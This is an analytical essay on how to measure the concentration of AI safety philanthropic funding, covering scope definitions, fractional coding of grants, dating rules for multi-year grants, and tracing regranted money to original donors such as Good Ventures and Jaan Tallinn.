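General community-building grants often support more than one cause. Open Philanthropy paid Michael Specter $62,000 to update and teach two courses at MIT on existential risk, which includes AI among other dangers. According to Manifund, one of Coefficient Giving's open calls covers events on catastrophic risk, effective altruism and related topics. Under the wide scope, such grants count in full. Under the middle scope, only a fraction should count, or nothing if the coder can't find evidence for a fraction.

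Work on digital minds is about whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. It mostly addresses harm to AI systems, so a definition of AI safety based on harm from them excludes it. Todd lists digital sentience among the areas that Good Ventures had stopped funding, along with the rationality community (including the forum LessWrong) and many Republican-leaning think tanks. Longview and Macroscopic have both worked on digital minds. Including these areas therefore lowers Good Ventures' share, because it adds mostly other donors' money. The best reason to write the rules down beforehand is that anyone who picks the scope after seeing the results can push the share in the direction they prefer.

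AI ethics and public-interest AI bring in a different set of donors. Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations, announced more than $18 million in pooled grants for work on democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism, education and other areas (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). McAleese would exclude nearly all of this money. It could be included because some of the grantees work on the governance of the same companies and systems as AI safety groups. These grantees would certainly belong in a study of who funds criticism of AI companies, but they fit a study of AI safety funding only under the wide scope.

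For-profit investments need their own column, because an investor may get the money back. Grants and investments can be hard to tell apart when the recipients of a grant later start a company. Mendel describes a request for $10,000 of computing that grew into a $1 million grant, after which the recipients founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving software correct. The $1 million counts as a grant, whatever the company is now worth.

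Manifund reports that, under a newer arrangement, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. A coder relying on labels could classify all of this money as malaria funding, or count the cash as AI safety funding and then count the donated shares as a second gift. It is simplest to record the cash once, as an investment for AI safety or biosecurity, and leave the shares out of any AI total.

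### Splitting mixed funders

Many funders give to several causes, so counting all or none of their money as AI safety funding would be wrong. Fractional coding instead assigns each grant a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weighted amounts.

An analyst classified SFF's 2025 round by looking at the websites of the 89 organisations recommended for money and giving each one or two causes. The low estimate for AI, $28.2 million, included only organisations that clearly worked mainly or entirely on AI. The high estimate, $30.6 million, added the full amount for every organisation with AI as one of its two causes. The average, $29.4 million, is 86% of the $34.2 million total. Averaging gives the clear AI organisations a weight of 1, the mixed ones ½ and the others 0.

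| Cause, SFF 2025 round | Low | High | Average | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17 million | $30.62 million | $29.40 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.25 million | $2.88 million | $2.57 million | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.29 million | $0.16 million | under 1% |
| Everything else | $1.32 million | $2.89 million | $2.11 million | 6% |

The range for AI is 82% to 89% of the round, so the ½ weight for mixed organisations makes little difference here. It would matter much more for a fund in which most recipients had two causes. The range accounts only for uncertainty about mixed organisations, not for the possibility that the analyst put an organisation under the wrong cause.

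A cruder method is to count a fixed fraction of a fund's total as AI safety funding. McAleese estimated that two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were related to AI safety and multiplied its 2023 total by that fraction. This is fine for a small fund in one year, but using the same fraction for later years would hide any change in what the fund supports.

Comparing fractions from different people is also risky. McAleese counted $13.2 million of SFF's $19.86 million as AI safety in 2024, or 66%. A different person coded the 2025 grants and got 86%. The rise may be mostly real, since advances in AI have drawn in both the fund and its grantees, but part of it could come from the change of coder. The 2024 total is also uncertain. According to Manifund, SFF's own chart shows $41 million, about twice the total McAleese used. Applying the same 66% to $41 million gives $27 million for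 AI safety, which would lower Open Philanthropy's 2024 share from 57% to 51%.

### Matching the two sides of the division

The scope has to be the same for the largest donor and for the total, and the published totals make this easy to get wrong. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled future donations from a 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion for "strict" AI safety. The Funder Bulletin's total for the same year, about $0.57 billion, is 2.6 times as much. Dividing the Bulletin's $409 million for Coefficient Giving by Chuzeville's total gives a share of 186%. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and field-building gives 160%. Only its $157 million for technical work is below the baseline, at 71%, but Chuzeville's post doesn't itemise the baseline, so it is a guess that these two figures have the same scope.

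A better approach is to recalculate both sides for each scope. For funders other than Coefficient Giving, the middle scope can start from the Bulletin's 2025 rows, with SFF's reduced to its $29.4 million for AI and the Long-Term Future Fund's reduced to two-thirds. Adding the $7.1 million in 2025 grants from the Future of Life Institute that Manifund reports but the Bulletin's table omits brings the total to about $158 million. The wide scope adds back the mixed money, except SFF's biosecurity grants, and includes Humanity AI's $18 million on the assumption that all of it fell in 2025.

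| Scope | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Other funders, 2025 | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $157 million | $10–158 million | 50–94% |
| Middle | $351 million | $158 million | 69% |
| Wide | $409 million | $179 million | 70% |

These shares treat Coefficient Giving as a single donor, so tracing the money back to its original donors would change them. The range under the narrow definition is wide because most funders don't separate technical research from the rest. Schmidt Sciences' $10 million is clearly technical, and the upper figure assumes that everyone else's AI money is too. If half of that money is technical, Coefficient Giving's share is 65%.

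The middle figure is probably a little low, since the description of the $351 million doesn't mention policy grants, while the other funders' totals include them. Another $50 million of policy money would raise it to 72%. The wide figure is more likely too high, because the $18 million comes from one announcement and can't be all that US foundations spend on public-interest AI. They would have to spend another $230 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half.

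With matched scopes, the best guesses for 2025 lie between 65% and 70%. Mismatched scopes produced figures as high as 186%, so matching them is a higher priority than deciding exactly which grants count as AI safety.

### Checking the coding

Barnes worked alone, mostly from grant names, and warned readers that there were "definitely errors". The easiest way to find out how many is to have two people classify the same grants independently, using the written rules, and compare their answers before discussing any of them. Coefficient Giving's two relevant lists have 232 entries for 2025, few enough for both people to code every one. Entries that combine several grants will be harder to code.

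The simplest agreement rate is the percentage of grants that both coders classified the same way. It flatters the coders when nearly everything is AI safety, because two people who marked grants at random would still agree often. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 86% of grants as AI safety. By chance they would agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, of grants. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

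Neither number reflects the size of the grants. Two coders could agree on 95% of rows and still disagree on a third of the money if one of the disputed rows were as large as the $160 million for Resolution. So it's worth also reporting the percentage of dollars they agreed on, and computing the largest donor's share once with all the disputed grants included and once with all of them excluded.

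## Assigning grants to years

A grant that lasts two or three years could reasonably be assigned to more than one year. Coefficient Giving described its three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI as more than double its previous four years of support, which must therefore have averaged less than $8.5 million a year. Recording the whole renewal in 2026 makes Epoch's annual funding appear to rise at least eightfold. Spreading it evenly over three years gives about $22.7 million a year, a bit under three times $8.5 million. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, which fits the second figure much better.

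The same thing happens to concentration when the largest donor makes most of the long grants. In the year of approval, its share includes two or three years of support, while the share of a smaller donor that renews its grants annually includes only one. The year after, the largest donor's share falls, even though its grantees are still spending its money. This is a bigger problem for 2026 than for earlier years, because Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that year.

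### Three dating rules

The approval rule counts the whole commitment on the date the funder approves it. It requires only an amount and a date, and it is the best record of what funders decided and when. But it includes money that funders may never pay out, such as the conditional $52 million in Resolution's grant, or the grants cancelled because of FTX's collapse in 2022.

The spreading rule divides the committed amount evenly over the grant's term. This comes closest to measuring the support grantees have in a given year, but the coder has to know the term.

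The cash rule counts what the funder paid in each year. It is the only rule that outsiders can check against tax filings. It doesn't necessarily remove the jump that the approval rule produces, because a funder may pay for three years up front. Funders' grant lists rarely give payment schedules, so outsiders usually have to wait for the filings.

A single funding commitment can span two years. For example, the OpenAI Foundation launched its first People-First AI Fund, a small programme worth $50 million, in 2025. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the foundation announced $40.5 million of grants that December and the other $9.5 million in June 2026. Dating the money by the awards instead of the fund's launch moves 19% of it from 2025 to 2026.

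### A worked example

Coefficient Giving granted $28.7 million to FAR.AI in September 2025. Its 2026 grants include more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch over three. The three-year term used here for FAR.AI's grant is an assumption. It fits the plans in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which run to 2028, but the announcement doesn't give the length of any grant.

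The example holds everything fixed except the years to which the FAR.AI grant is assigned. It assumes that other donors give $158 million every year, the middle-scope estimate for 2025. Coefficient Giving's other grants stay at $322.3 million a year, which is its reported $351 million for 2025 minus the FAR.AI grant. The spreading rule here divides the grant into equal parts, one per calendar year, starting in the year of approval.

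| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three grants, booked at approval | $28.7 million | $138.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| The three grants, spread over their terms | $9.6 million | $67.2 million | $67.2 million | $22.7 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share, approval rule | 69% | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Coefficient Giving's share, spreading rule | 68% | 71% | 71% | 69% |

Coefficient Giving's share falls by seven percentage points between 2026 and 2027 under the approval rule. It stays the same under the spreading rule because the three grantees have the same amount to spend in both years. The uncertainty about the term of FAR.AI's grant has little effect, since replacing that grant with BlueDot's $25.6 million grant from 2025, which Manifund lists as lasting three years, changes each share by about 0.2 points at most.

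The real effect is probably larger, since the $322.3 million also includes multi-year grants. If every Coefficient Giving grant lasted two years, the funder's 2025 figure would be the average of the $168 million it committed in 2024 and the $351 million in 2025, or about $260 million, and its share would fall from 69% to 62%. The same averaging would cut the 2026 share implied by Manifund's forecasts from 54% to 44%. So whether one funder supplied more than half of the money in 2026 could depend only on how grants are assigned to years.

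The last comparison is unfair to Coefficient Giving in one respect, because it spreads only one funder's grants over several years. A proper calculation applies the same rule to every funder. Manifund's 2026 column also mixes the two methods. It counts Coefficient Giving's commitments in full but spreads the €50 million that the German investor Jan Beckers has promised over three to seven years, so it includes only about $10 million for his fund. Counting his promise in full would lower Coefficient Giving's share by only about a percentage point, but a larger promise could matter much more.

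The spreading rule is the better choice for the main series, with the approval series beside it. Three details need care:

- When the start date is known, spread by month. Only four months of a three-year grant that begins in September 2025 fall in that year, so FAR.AI's 2025 portion would be $3.2 million, not $9.6 million.
- When the term is unknown, compute the share with terms of one, two and three years and report the range.
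- Stop the series at the last year with complete records. The three grants already put $67.2 million into 2027, where donors who make one-year grants have nothing yet, so a share for 2027 would come out absurdly high.

### Why recent years look small

Funders publish grants late and often list them under their original dates. In the second half of October 2026, EA Funds added seven first-quarter grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to its database, which raised the fund's recorded total for 2026 from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. EA Funds' chart of payouts already showed $1.52 million, so the database still held less than half of that amount. The Future of Life Institute published its list of 2025 grants in July 2026.

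Some awards have no date. Schmidt Sciences lists a second group of 21 AI safety projects without saying when it chose them. Manifund placed them in early 2026 because the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford announced two of the awards that March.

Grant dates also change after publication. The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund dropped by $12 million nine months after the year ended. This lowers Coefficient Giving's share of Manifund's 2025 total only from 73% to 72%, but $12 million is more than the whole field received in 2017.

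Estimating a full year's grants by scaling up a partial year often goes wrong. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco Rubens judged how complete each funder's 2025 records were and adjusted them accordingly. For GiveWell, a charity evaluator, the records looked complete to the end of June, so he dropped anything later and doubled the rest. A reader then pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year. Rubens's estimate was about $195 million, or 56% of that amount.

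Doubling a funder's first-half total works only if the funder gives at a steady rate and has published all its grants from that half. Coefficient Giving's pace is far from steady. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about a third of the $1 billion it expects to commit that year. Even if it committed the rest evenly over the other eleven months, doubling its first-half total would yield about $707 million, nearly 30% too little.

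The GiveWell estimate was only part of the problem with the decline that Rubens reported and later withdrew. A reader calculated from his figures that funding for the category including AI and pandemics fell 13% between 2022 and 2024, a period that excludes the unreliable 2025 data, but Open Philanthropy's 2024 records were also incomplete. When Rubens corrected both years, he warned that the new figures were much less comparable with earlier ones, which he had not adjusted in the same way. The corrected series is therefore also poor evidence of a rise.

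A better adjustment uses each funder's own history of delays. If 60% of a funder's grants by value have typically appeared by 1 November, dividing the total visible on that date by 0.6 estimates the eventual total. The method requires dated copies of the lists from several years, and it still can't predict a month like August 2026.

It is reasonable to wait twelve months after a year ends before trusting its share under the approval or spreading rule, to allow for the late lists and re-dating described above. The wait should be longer if two copies of the records saved three months apart give shares that differ by more than one percentage point. Under the cash rule, the wait should be about eighteen months, because a charity whose financial year ends in June may not file its accounts for the second half of 2025 until May 2027. In December 2026, the 2024 share is therefore usable, the 2025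 share is provisional, and any 2026 share is a forecast.

### Forecasts, pledges, agreements and payments

Announcements of future giving are even harder to date, because some of the money has no recipient yet. A forecast is the amount a funder expects to give, and a pledge is a promise to give, often without named recipients. An approved agreement commits a sum to a particular grantee, and a payment is money the funder has already transferred.

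News coverage can turn an expectation into a pledge, or a twelve-month period into a calendar year. In March, Taylor (2026), who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. The next day Beaty (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, called it a pledge. The headline tied the whole sum to job losses, though Taylor had listed four areas, including disease research and AI resilience. By June, Inside Philanthropy was describing the sum as $1 billion "in 2026", although Taylor's twelve months run to March 2027.

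By late September the foundation had made real progress towards the goal but had not paid out most of the money. The last three figures below come from Manifund's account of an Inside Philanthropy article dated 29 September 2026.

| Stage | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|
| Long-term commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion |
| Forecast for the year from March 2026, all programmes | At least $1 billion |
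| Announced commitments, all programmes | $815 million |
| Approved grant agreements, all programmes | Over $750 million |
| Paid, all programmes | Nearly $200 million |

The foundation measures its progress towards $1 billion by approved agreements, so it could reach the target before paying out most of the cash. Much of the money also goes to causes unrelated to AI safety. For example, the $50 million in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) goes to 163 local service, arts and journalism nonprofits. The only firm public figure for AI resilience is still the $130 million or more from June.

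These choices have a large effect on the 2026 forecast. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety, which puts Coefficient Giving's share at 54%. Using $130 million instead raises that share to 58%, and leaving the foundation out until it publishes its grants raises it to 62%. Counting the foundation's full $1 billion as AI safety would lower the share to 38%, but this is plainly wrong. The 62% figure has a less obvious fault, because it includes forecast grants from Coefficient Giving but would count only published grants from the OpenAI Foundation.

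Pledges can also go unfulfilled. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that this seems not to have materialised, and the figure is gone from the fund's website. Recording the pledge as giving would have made the fund look like a large donor on the basis of an announcement alone. Forecasts and pledges belong in a separate sheet until a named grantee has an approved agreement.

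### Inflation, currency and gifts of shares

Inflation affects growth rates and sums across years, but not a donor's share of funding within a single year, because the same adjustment applies to the donor's grants and to the total. Rubens converted his series to 2025 dollars, which was one reason his totals differed from those in an earlier version of the analysis.

Exchange rates can change a donor's share of funding, since only some donors give in pounds or euros. The simplest rule is to convert a commitment at the rate on its approval date and a payment at the rate on its payment date. If a grant is spread over several years, using the approval rate for the whole term prevents currency movements from looking like changes in the donor's giving.

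Gifts of shares and cryptocurrency should be counted at their market value on the day the recipient gets them, with the later sale price recorded separately. This matters most for volatile assets, such as the very large cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Shares that a foundation holds are not grants. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion when the company restructured, but none of it counts until the foundation gives something away, and a single holding that large would be hard to sell quickly. Donated computing power needs a note on who valued it. NVIDIA, for instance, put the value of its five-year commitment to British research on AI agents at $250 million.

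### A three-year moving average

A few large grants can dominate one year even after spreading, so a three-year moving average is worth showing beside the yearly series. In the worked example, the yearly shares for 2025 to 2027 are 69%, 74% and 67% under the approval rule, and 68%, 71% and 71% under the spreading rule. Both average 70%, so the moving average is most useful for older grants that can't be spread because nobody recorded their terms.

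A three-year moving average of the largest donor's share should be the plain average of the three yearly shares. Dividing the donor's three-year total by all giving over the same period would let the latest year dominate when funding grows this fast. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026, for example, is about two-thirds of its total commitments for 2024 to 2026. Any moving average reacts slowly, however. If a second very large donor arrived in one year, the yearly share would fall at once, but the average would take three years to show the full change.

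## Tracing regranted money to its original donor

Some grants in a merged dataset are payments from one funder to another. A researcher who counts both the payment to an intermediary and the grants the intermediary makes with it counts the same dollars twice. Dropping the first payment avoids this but attributes the original donor's money to the intermediary.

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese left Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund out of his totals. This avoids counting the money twice, but it credits some of Open Philanthropy's money to the fund. For 2023, he estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million, which puts Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' total at 57%. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future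 Fund $3.1 million that year, nearly half of the $6.67 million that the fund granted across all causes. Attributing the same fraction of the fund's AI safety grants to Open Philanthropy raises its share to 60%.

A grant can also appear twice when no money has moved between funders. ARM Fund grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, and its *Grants* page lists AI safety grants that its team recommended while working for the older fund, including $200,000 for David Krueger's group at Cambridge. A script that copied both funds' pages would record that grant twice. The same applies to the Lightspeed Grants recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund included in one of its earlier rounds, where they made up $9.62 million of the $21.29 million total.

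Even a government agency can be an intermediary. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Counting the whole programme as government money would wrongly attribute a quarter of it to taxpayers.

### The attribution formula

To trace the money, first list each intermediary's income by source. Then take payments between funders out of the total, so that only grants to final recipients remain. Finally, assign each intermediary's grants to its donors in proportion to their gifts. A donor's full giving is then

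*D* + *s*₁*G*₁ + *s*₂*G*₂ + …

where *D* is what the donor gave directly to final recipients, *G*₁ is what the first intermediary granted to final recipients, and *s*₁ is the fraction of that intermediary's income that came from the donor.

Money often passes through two or more intermediaries, and a pair of tables can handle this. Table *A* has a row for each intermediary and a column for each original donor, and contains the fraction of the intermediary's income that came directly from that donor. Table *B* contains the fractions that came from other intermediaries. Each intermediary's fractions across the two tables add up to 1. Treating the tables as matrices, the fraction of each intermediary's money that traces back to each donor is

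*S* = *A* + *BA* + *B*²*A* + … = (*I* − *B*)⁻¹*A*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* covers money that went through one intermediary, *BA* covers money that went through two, and so on. The formula also works if two intermediaries fund each other, provided that all the money originally came from outside.

Here is a small invented case with two donors and two funds:

| | To final recipients | To Fund P | To Fund Q |
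|---|---|---|---|
| Donor X | $50 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Donor Y | $10 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Fund P | $7 million | – | $3 million |
| Fund Q | $5 million | $0 | – |

Fund P gets 60% of its income from X and 40% from Y. Fund Q gets 60% from Fund P and 40% from Y, so X provides 36% of Fund Q's money (0.6 × 0.6) and Y provides 64%. X's giving is therefore $50 million directly, plus 60% of Fund P's $7 million and 36% of Fund Q's $5 million, for a total of $56 million. Y's total is $16 million, so X's share of all giving is 78%.

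Adding up the four lists of grants gives a total of $87 million and a 64% share for X. Removing the transfers but crediting each grant to whoever made it gives the right total, $72 million, and a 69% share for X. Both methods understate the largest donor's share in this example, because the first inflates the total and the second credits the funds with $6 million that came from X.

The two funds in this example spend everything they receive, so X's $56 million is all the money X paid out, and calculating it doesn't require matrices. The formula becomes useful when a fund saves some of its income or gives to several causes. For example, if only $2 million of Fund Q's grants were for AI safety, X's credit through Fund Q would fall from $1.8 million to $0.72 million.

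Dividing each regranted sum among donors in proportion to their contributions is a convention, used because nobody can tell whose dollar in a shared bank account paid for which grant. It shouldn't override better information, so if a donor gave money for a named project, that grant should be attributed entirely to that donor.

Official aid statistics use much the same convention. Governments give money to agencies such as the World Bank, which pool it and spend it in many countries. The OECD, which compiles the statistics, counts a government's contributions to an agency's general budget as multilateral aid and then imputes them to the countries where the agency spent money. If a government gives an agency $100 million and the agency spends 5% of its general budget in Kenya, the government's imputed aid to Kenya is $5 million. Money that a government earmarks for a particular country or project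 counts as bilateral aid, even when an agency delivers it.

The OECD's calculation starts with a donor's contributions and estimates how they were spent, whereas the formula above starts with a fund's grants and estimates how much of the money came from each donor. The two methods give the same donor totals if the fund spends all its income in the year it arrives, and only on the causes being counted. The OECD has a big practical advantage because governments report their contributions to each agency, while most AI safety intermediaries publish much more detail about their grants than about their income.

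### Five intermediaries

The table gives the best available breakdown of income for five intermediaries. All the figures except the Long-Term Future Fund's come from Manifund and from Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announced a platform where several funders choose grants together.

| Intermediary | Whose money |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 | About 40% Open Philanthropy, 50% direct donations, 10% other institutions |
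| BlueDot Impact, all money raised by September 2026 | At least 36% Coefficient Giving |
| Manifund, January to October 2026 | About 39% AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the rest unspecified |
| Lightcone Commons, first round as planned in July 2026 | 41% Tallinn, 21% Moskovitz, 21% two anonymous donors, 16% two other funds, 1% two individuals |
| SFF, main round of 2026 | 54% Tallinn, 46% Moskovitz |

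**Long-Term Future Fund.** Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. If the 2022 percentages applied to the whole period, $4.9 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. If two-thirds of the grants were for AI safety, as McAleese estimated for 2023, Open Philanthropy's share of the AI safety grants was about $3.2 million. McAleese also wrote that "about half" of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, which would raise that share to $4.1 million.

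The fund's other institutional donors have included SFF. The managers wrote in Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report that they had applied to SFF for $1–1.5 million and expected to spend $3–8 million that year. A grant of that size could have been from an eighth to half of the year's spending, so applying one year's donor percentages to another year is risky. Applying them to 2026 is even riskier, because the fund was then spending its last $3.7 million, some of which donors may have given years earlier.

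Coefficient Giving's three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact is 36% of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive said it had raised. The actual share is higher, because Coefficient Giving made another grant in September 2026 when it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. BlueDot had given away $9.15 million by 1 November, so a share of 36% or more means at least $3.3 million of that traces back to Coefficient Giving.

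It's better to keep Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot in the total and drop the part of BlueDot's own grants that this money funded. Removing the whole $25.6 million as a transfer between funders would also remove what BlueDot spends on its own courses and staff. A search for duplicates within one year would miss this overlap, because Coefficient Giving made its grant in 2025 and BlueDot made nearly all of its grants in 2026.

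The Manifund regrantors in the ledger spend budgets that donors to Manifund have delegated to them, but Manifund's records can make these grants look like personal gifts. For example, Manifund lists $200,000 for the research group Forethought beside the name of the researcher Neel Nanda, and another regrantor's comment begins "Donating 50k". A coder could easily record both people as original donors.

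The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund granted $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026, while donations across the whole platform came to $7.05 million. Adding the two funders' totals probably counts that $2.77 million twice. Money from grantmaking.ai, a programme housed at Manifund, is easy to trace because a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi, funded its whole $1 million round.

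Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first Lightcone Commons round added up to about $24.3 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The money from the Long-Term Future Fund passed through two intermediaries. If that fund still had the same mix of donors as in 2022, $0.8 million of its contribution originally came from Open Philanthropy. Assuming Good Ventures had supplied all of Open Philanthropy's gift, adding this amount to Moskovitz's own contribution would raise his share of the planned round from 21% to 24%.

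By November the expected total was about $45 million, and the site no longer listed the anonymous donors or gave amounts for Tallinn and Moskovitz. Moskovitz paid for 11% of the round if he kept to $5 million, but he paid over $9 million if the percentages at launch still held. Lightcone Commons has since posted a report on the completed round, and any amounts confirmed there should replace these estimates.

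The platform splits a project's cost in proportion to the budgets of the funders who want it. Suppose a funder with $10 million to give wants a project to receive $100,000, and another with $5 million wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000. The smaller funder pays $83,333 in total, or 56% of the grant, whereas a proportional split of the whole pool would assign it only a third. The difference affects how much of one organisation's budget a donor supplies, but not the donor's total for the round.

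Grants made through Lightcone Commons can also be counted twice. People with a special budget can make a grant immediately, and the next round then repays that budget from the first money allocated to the same project. A $10,000 advance and its $10,000 repayment therefore count as a single $10,000 gift.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names Tallinn as the only funder of its 2025 round, so that round's grants can all be credited to him. Most people credit SFF's grants this way, but the 2026 round had two funders. When SFF announced the results, Tallinn was funding $34.10 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The 2026 application page calls Tallinn "the Funder", but it describes the round as SFF had planned it, before Moskovitz joined. SFF expects to distribute another $0.51 million in association with the round, which the published split doesn't cover.

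Crediting the whole round to Tallinn would overstate his part by 85%. The correction matters much less for Moskovitz, whose $29.03 million is small compared with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Adding the planned amounts for Lightcone Commons brings Tallinn's total for the year across the two programmes to about $44 million and Moskovitz's to about $34 million, excluding what Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving.

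Manifund describes this as the first SFF round for more than one funder. But SFF's page for the round that included Lightspeed's recommendations already refers to "Funders" in the plural, so each older round needs checking too.

### Double counting is the smaller problem

Manifund says the double-counted money in its Bulletin shouldn't change the overall picture much, and the known overlaps for 2026 support this. They include the $2.77 million described above, about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund to Lightcone Commons, and possibly some or all of the $11 million that Manifund expects BlueDot to give. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic might also both include *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, their joint call for proposals worth around $10 million, in their totals.

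These overlaps total at most $26 million out of forecasts of about $1.85 billion. Subtracting all of them from the other funders' totals would raise Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 55%. There may be other, unpublished overlaps, especially among the clients of donor advisers, but they would have to be many times larger to matter as much as whose money Coefficient Giving is spending.

### How much of Coefficient Giving's total is Good Ventures' money

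Donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled their giving through Coefficient Giving in 2025, to over $200 million of the at least $1 billion it directed. Both sums cover all causes, and Coefficient Giving hasn't published how much went to AI, so the possible range for Good Ventures' contribution to the AI funding is wide.

The calculation below uses the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Other funders gave about $158 million under the middle definition of AI safety. Adding these amounts and subtracting the $1.75 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund that year leaves a total of about $507 million.

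| Assumption about the $200 million from other donors | Good Ventures' AI giving, 2025 | Share of $507 million |
|---|---|---|
| None of it went to these AI grants | $351 million | 69% |
| It supplied a fifth of them, as it did across all causes | $281 million | 55% |
| All of it went to these AI grants | $151 million | 30% |

The scenario in the bottom row is very unlikely, because Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes and seeks outside donors for many of them. Good Ventures' share would fall below half only if the other donors had supplied more than about $97 million of the AI money, which is nearly half of everything they gave through Coefficient Giving.

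Open Philanthropy's past practice gives some reason to favour the top of the range. Its lists left out most other donors' money, and if the 2025 list for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund did too, nearly all of the fund's $324.3 million came from Good Ventures, which would be 64% of the total. But Coefficient Giving now presents its funds as open to many donors, so the lists may include more outside money than they used to. A range of 55–69% seems reasonable for 2025. Coefficient Giving could settle the question by publishing how much of the fund's money came from Good Ventures.

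Whether Good Ventures' share for 2026 is above half could depend on this distinction. If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's combined share would be about 57%. If a fifth came from other donors, it would be 46%. Both figures include the gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons, with overlaps removed.

The correction also affects the trend. Outside donors supplied about 15% of Open Philanthropy's money in 2024 and roughly 20% of Coefficient Giving's in 2025. A series that counts Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as one donor would not show any resulting fall in Good Ventures' share.

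### Money that nobody outside can trace

The original donor of some money is unknown even when the amount is known. Longview directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, mostly for clients it doesn't name. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, estimated at $15 million, doesn't publish its donors either. Donor-advised funds also hide the original donor. Lightcone Commons lets funders pay from a donor-advised fund, a limited liability company or a personal bank account, so one person's gifts could appear under three names.

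Untraced money is already included in the total, so its effect on the largest donor's share is easy to bound. If *L* is the amount traced to the largest donor, *U* is the untraced amount, and *T* is the total, the donor's true share lies between *L*/*T* and (*L* + *U*)/*T*. For 2025, using the middle estimate of $281 million for Good Ventures and treating the $75 million from Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as untraced gives a range of 55% to 70%. Combining the extreme assumptions about Coefficient Giving and these two funders widens the range to 30% to 84%.

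The upper end of each range assumes that all of the untraced money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. That is hard to believe for the money from Longview's clients, since the couple already have Coefficient Giving to advise them. The untraced money creates much more uncertainty about who the second-largest donor is. Longview's $60 million of AI giving could have come from sixty small donors giving $1 million each, or from a single client who gave about twice as much as Tallinn gave to AI safety through SFF that year.

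A funder's general statements can narrow the bounds. Astralis, which planned to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, says its money comes from "well over a dozen donors" and that no single donor dominates. If that means nobody gave more than half, the largest possible gift is $50 million. If thirteen donors gave equally, each gave under $8 million. Astralis also refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which rules out some of the field's likely new donors.

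An anonymous donor may already be in the dataset under their own name. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. The main calculation should treat them as two donors, and a second calculation can treat them as one to test how the result changes. Every anonymous gift should be included in *U* when calculating the largest donor's upper bound.

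Splitting the $10 million AI Safety Fund equally among the eight backers that the Frontier Model Forum names would credit Tallinn with $1.25 million. This figure is only a placeholder, since the individual amounts are unpublished and his true contribution could be almost anything up to the full $10 million. Other pooled funds that name their backers but not the amounts, including the UK's Alignment Project, can be handled in the same way.

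### Who counts as one donor

Tracing produces a list of people and organisations, some of them closely connected. A workable rule is to attribute gifts to one donor if they come from the same fortune and the same people can block them.

Spouses count as one donor if they give from a shared fortune, and as two if they keep their wealth separate and give independently. Moskovitz and Tuna are one donor, as are Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The same rule applies to siblings. The German investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa founded the Global Technology Risk Foundation together, but he is the donor because he promised its €50 million.

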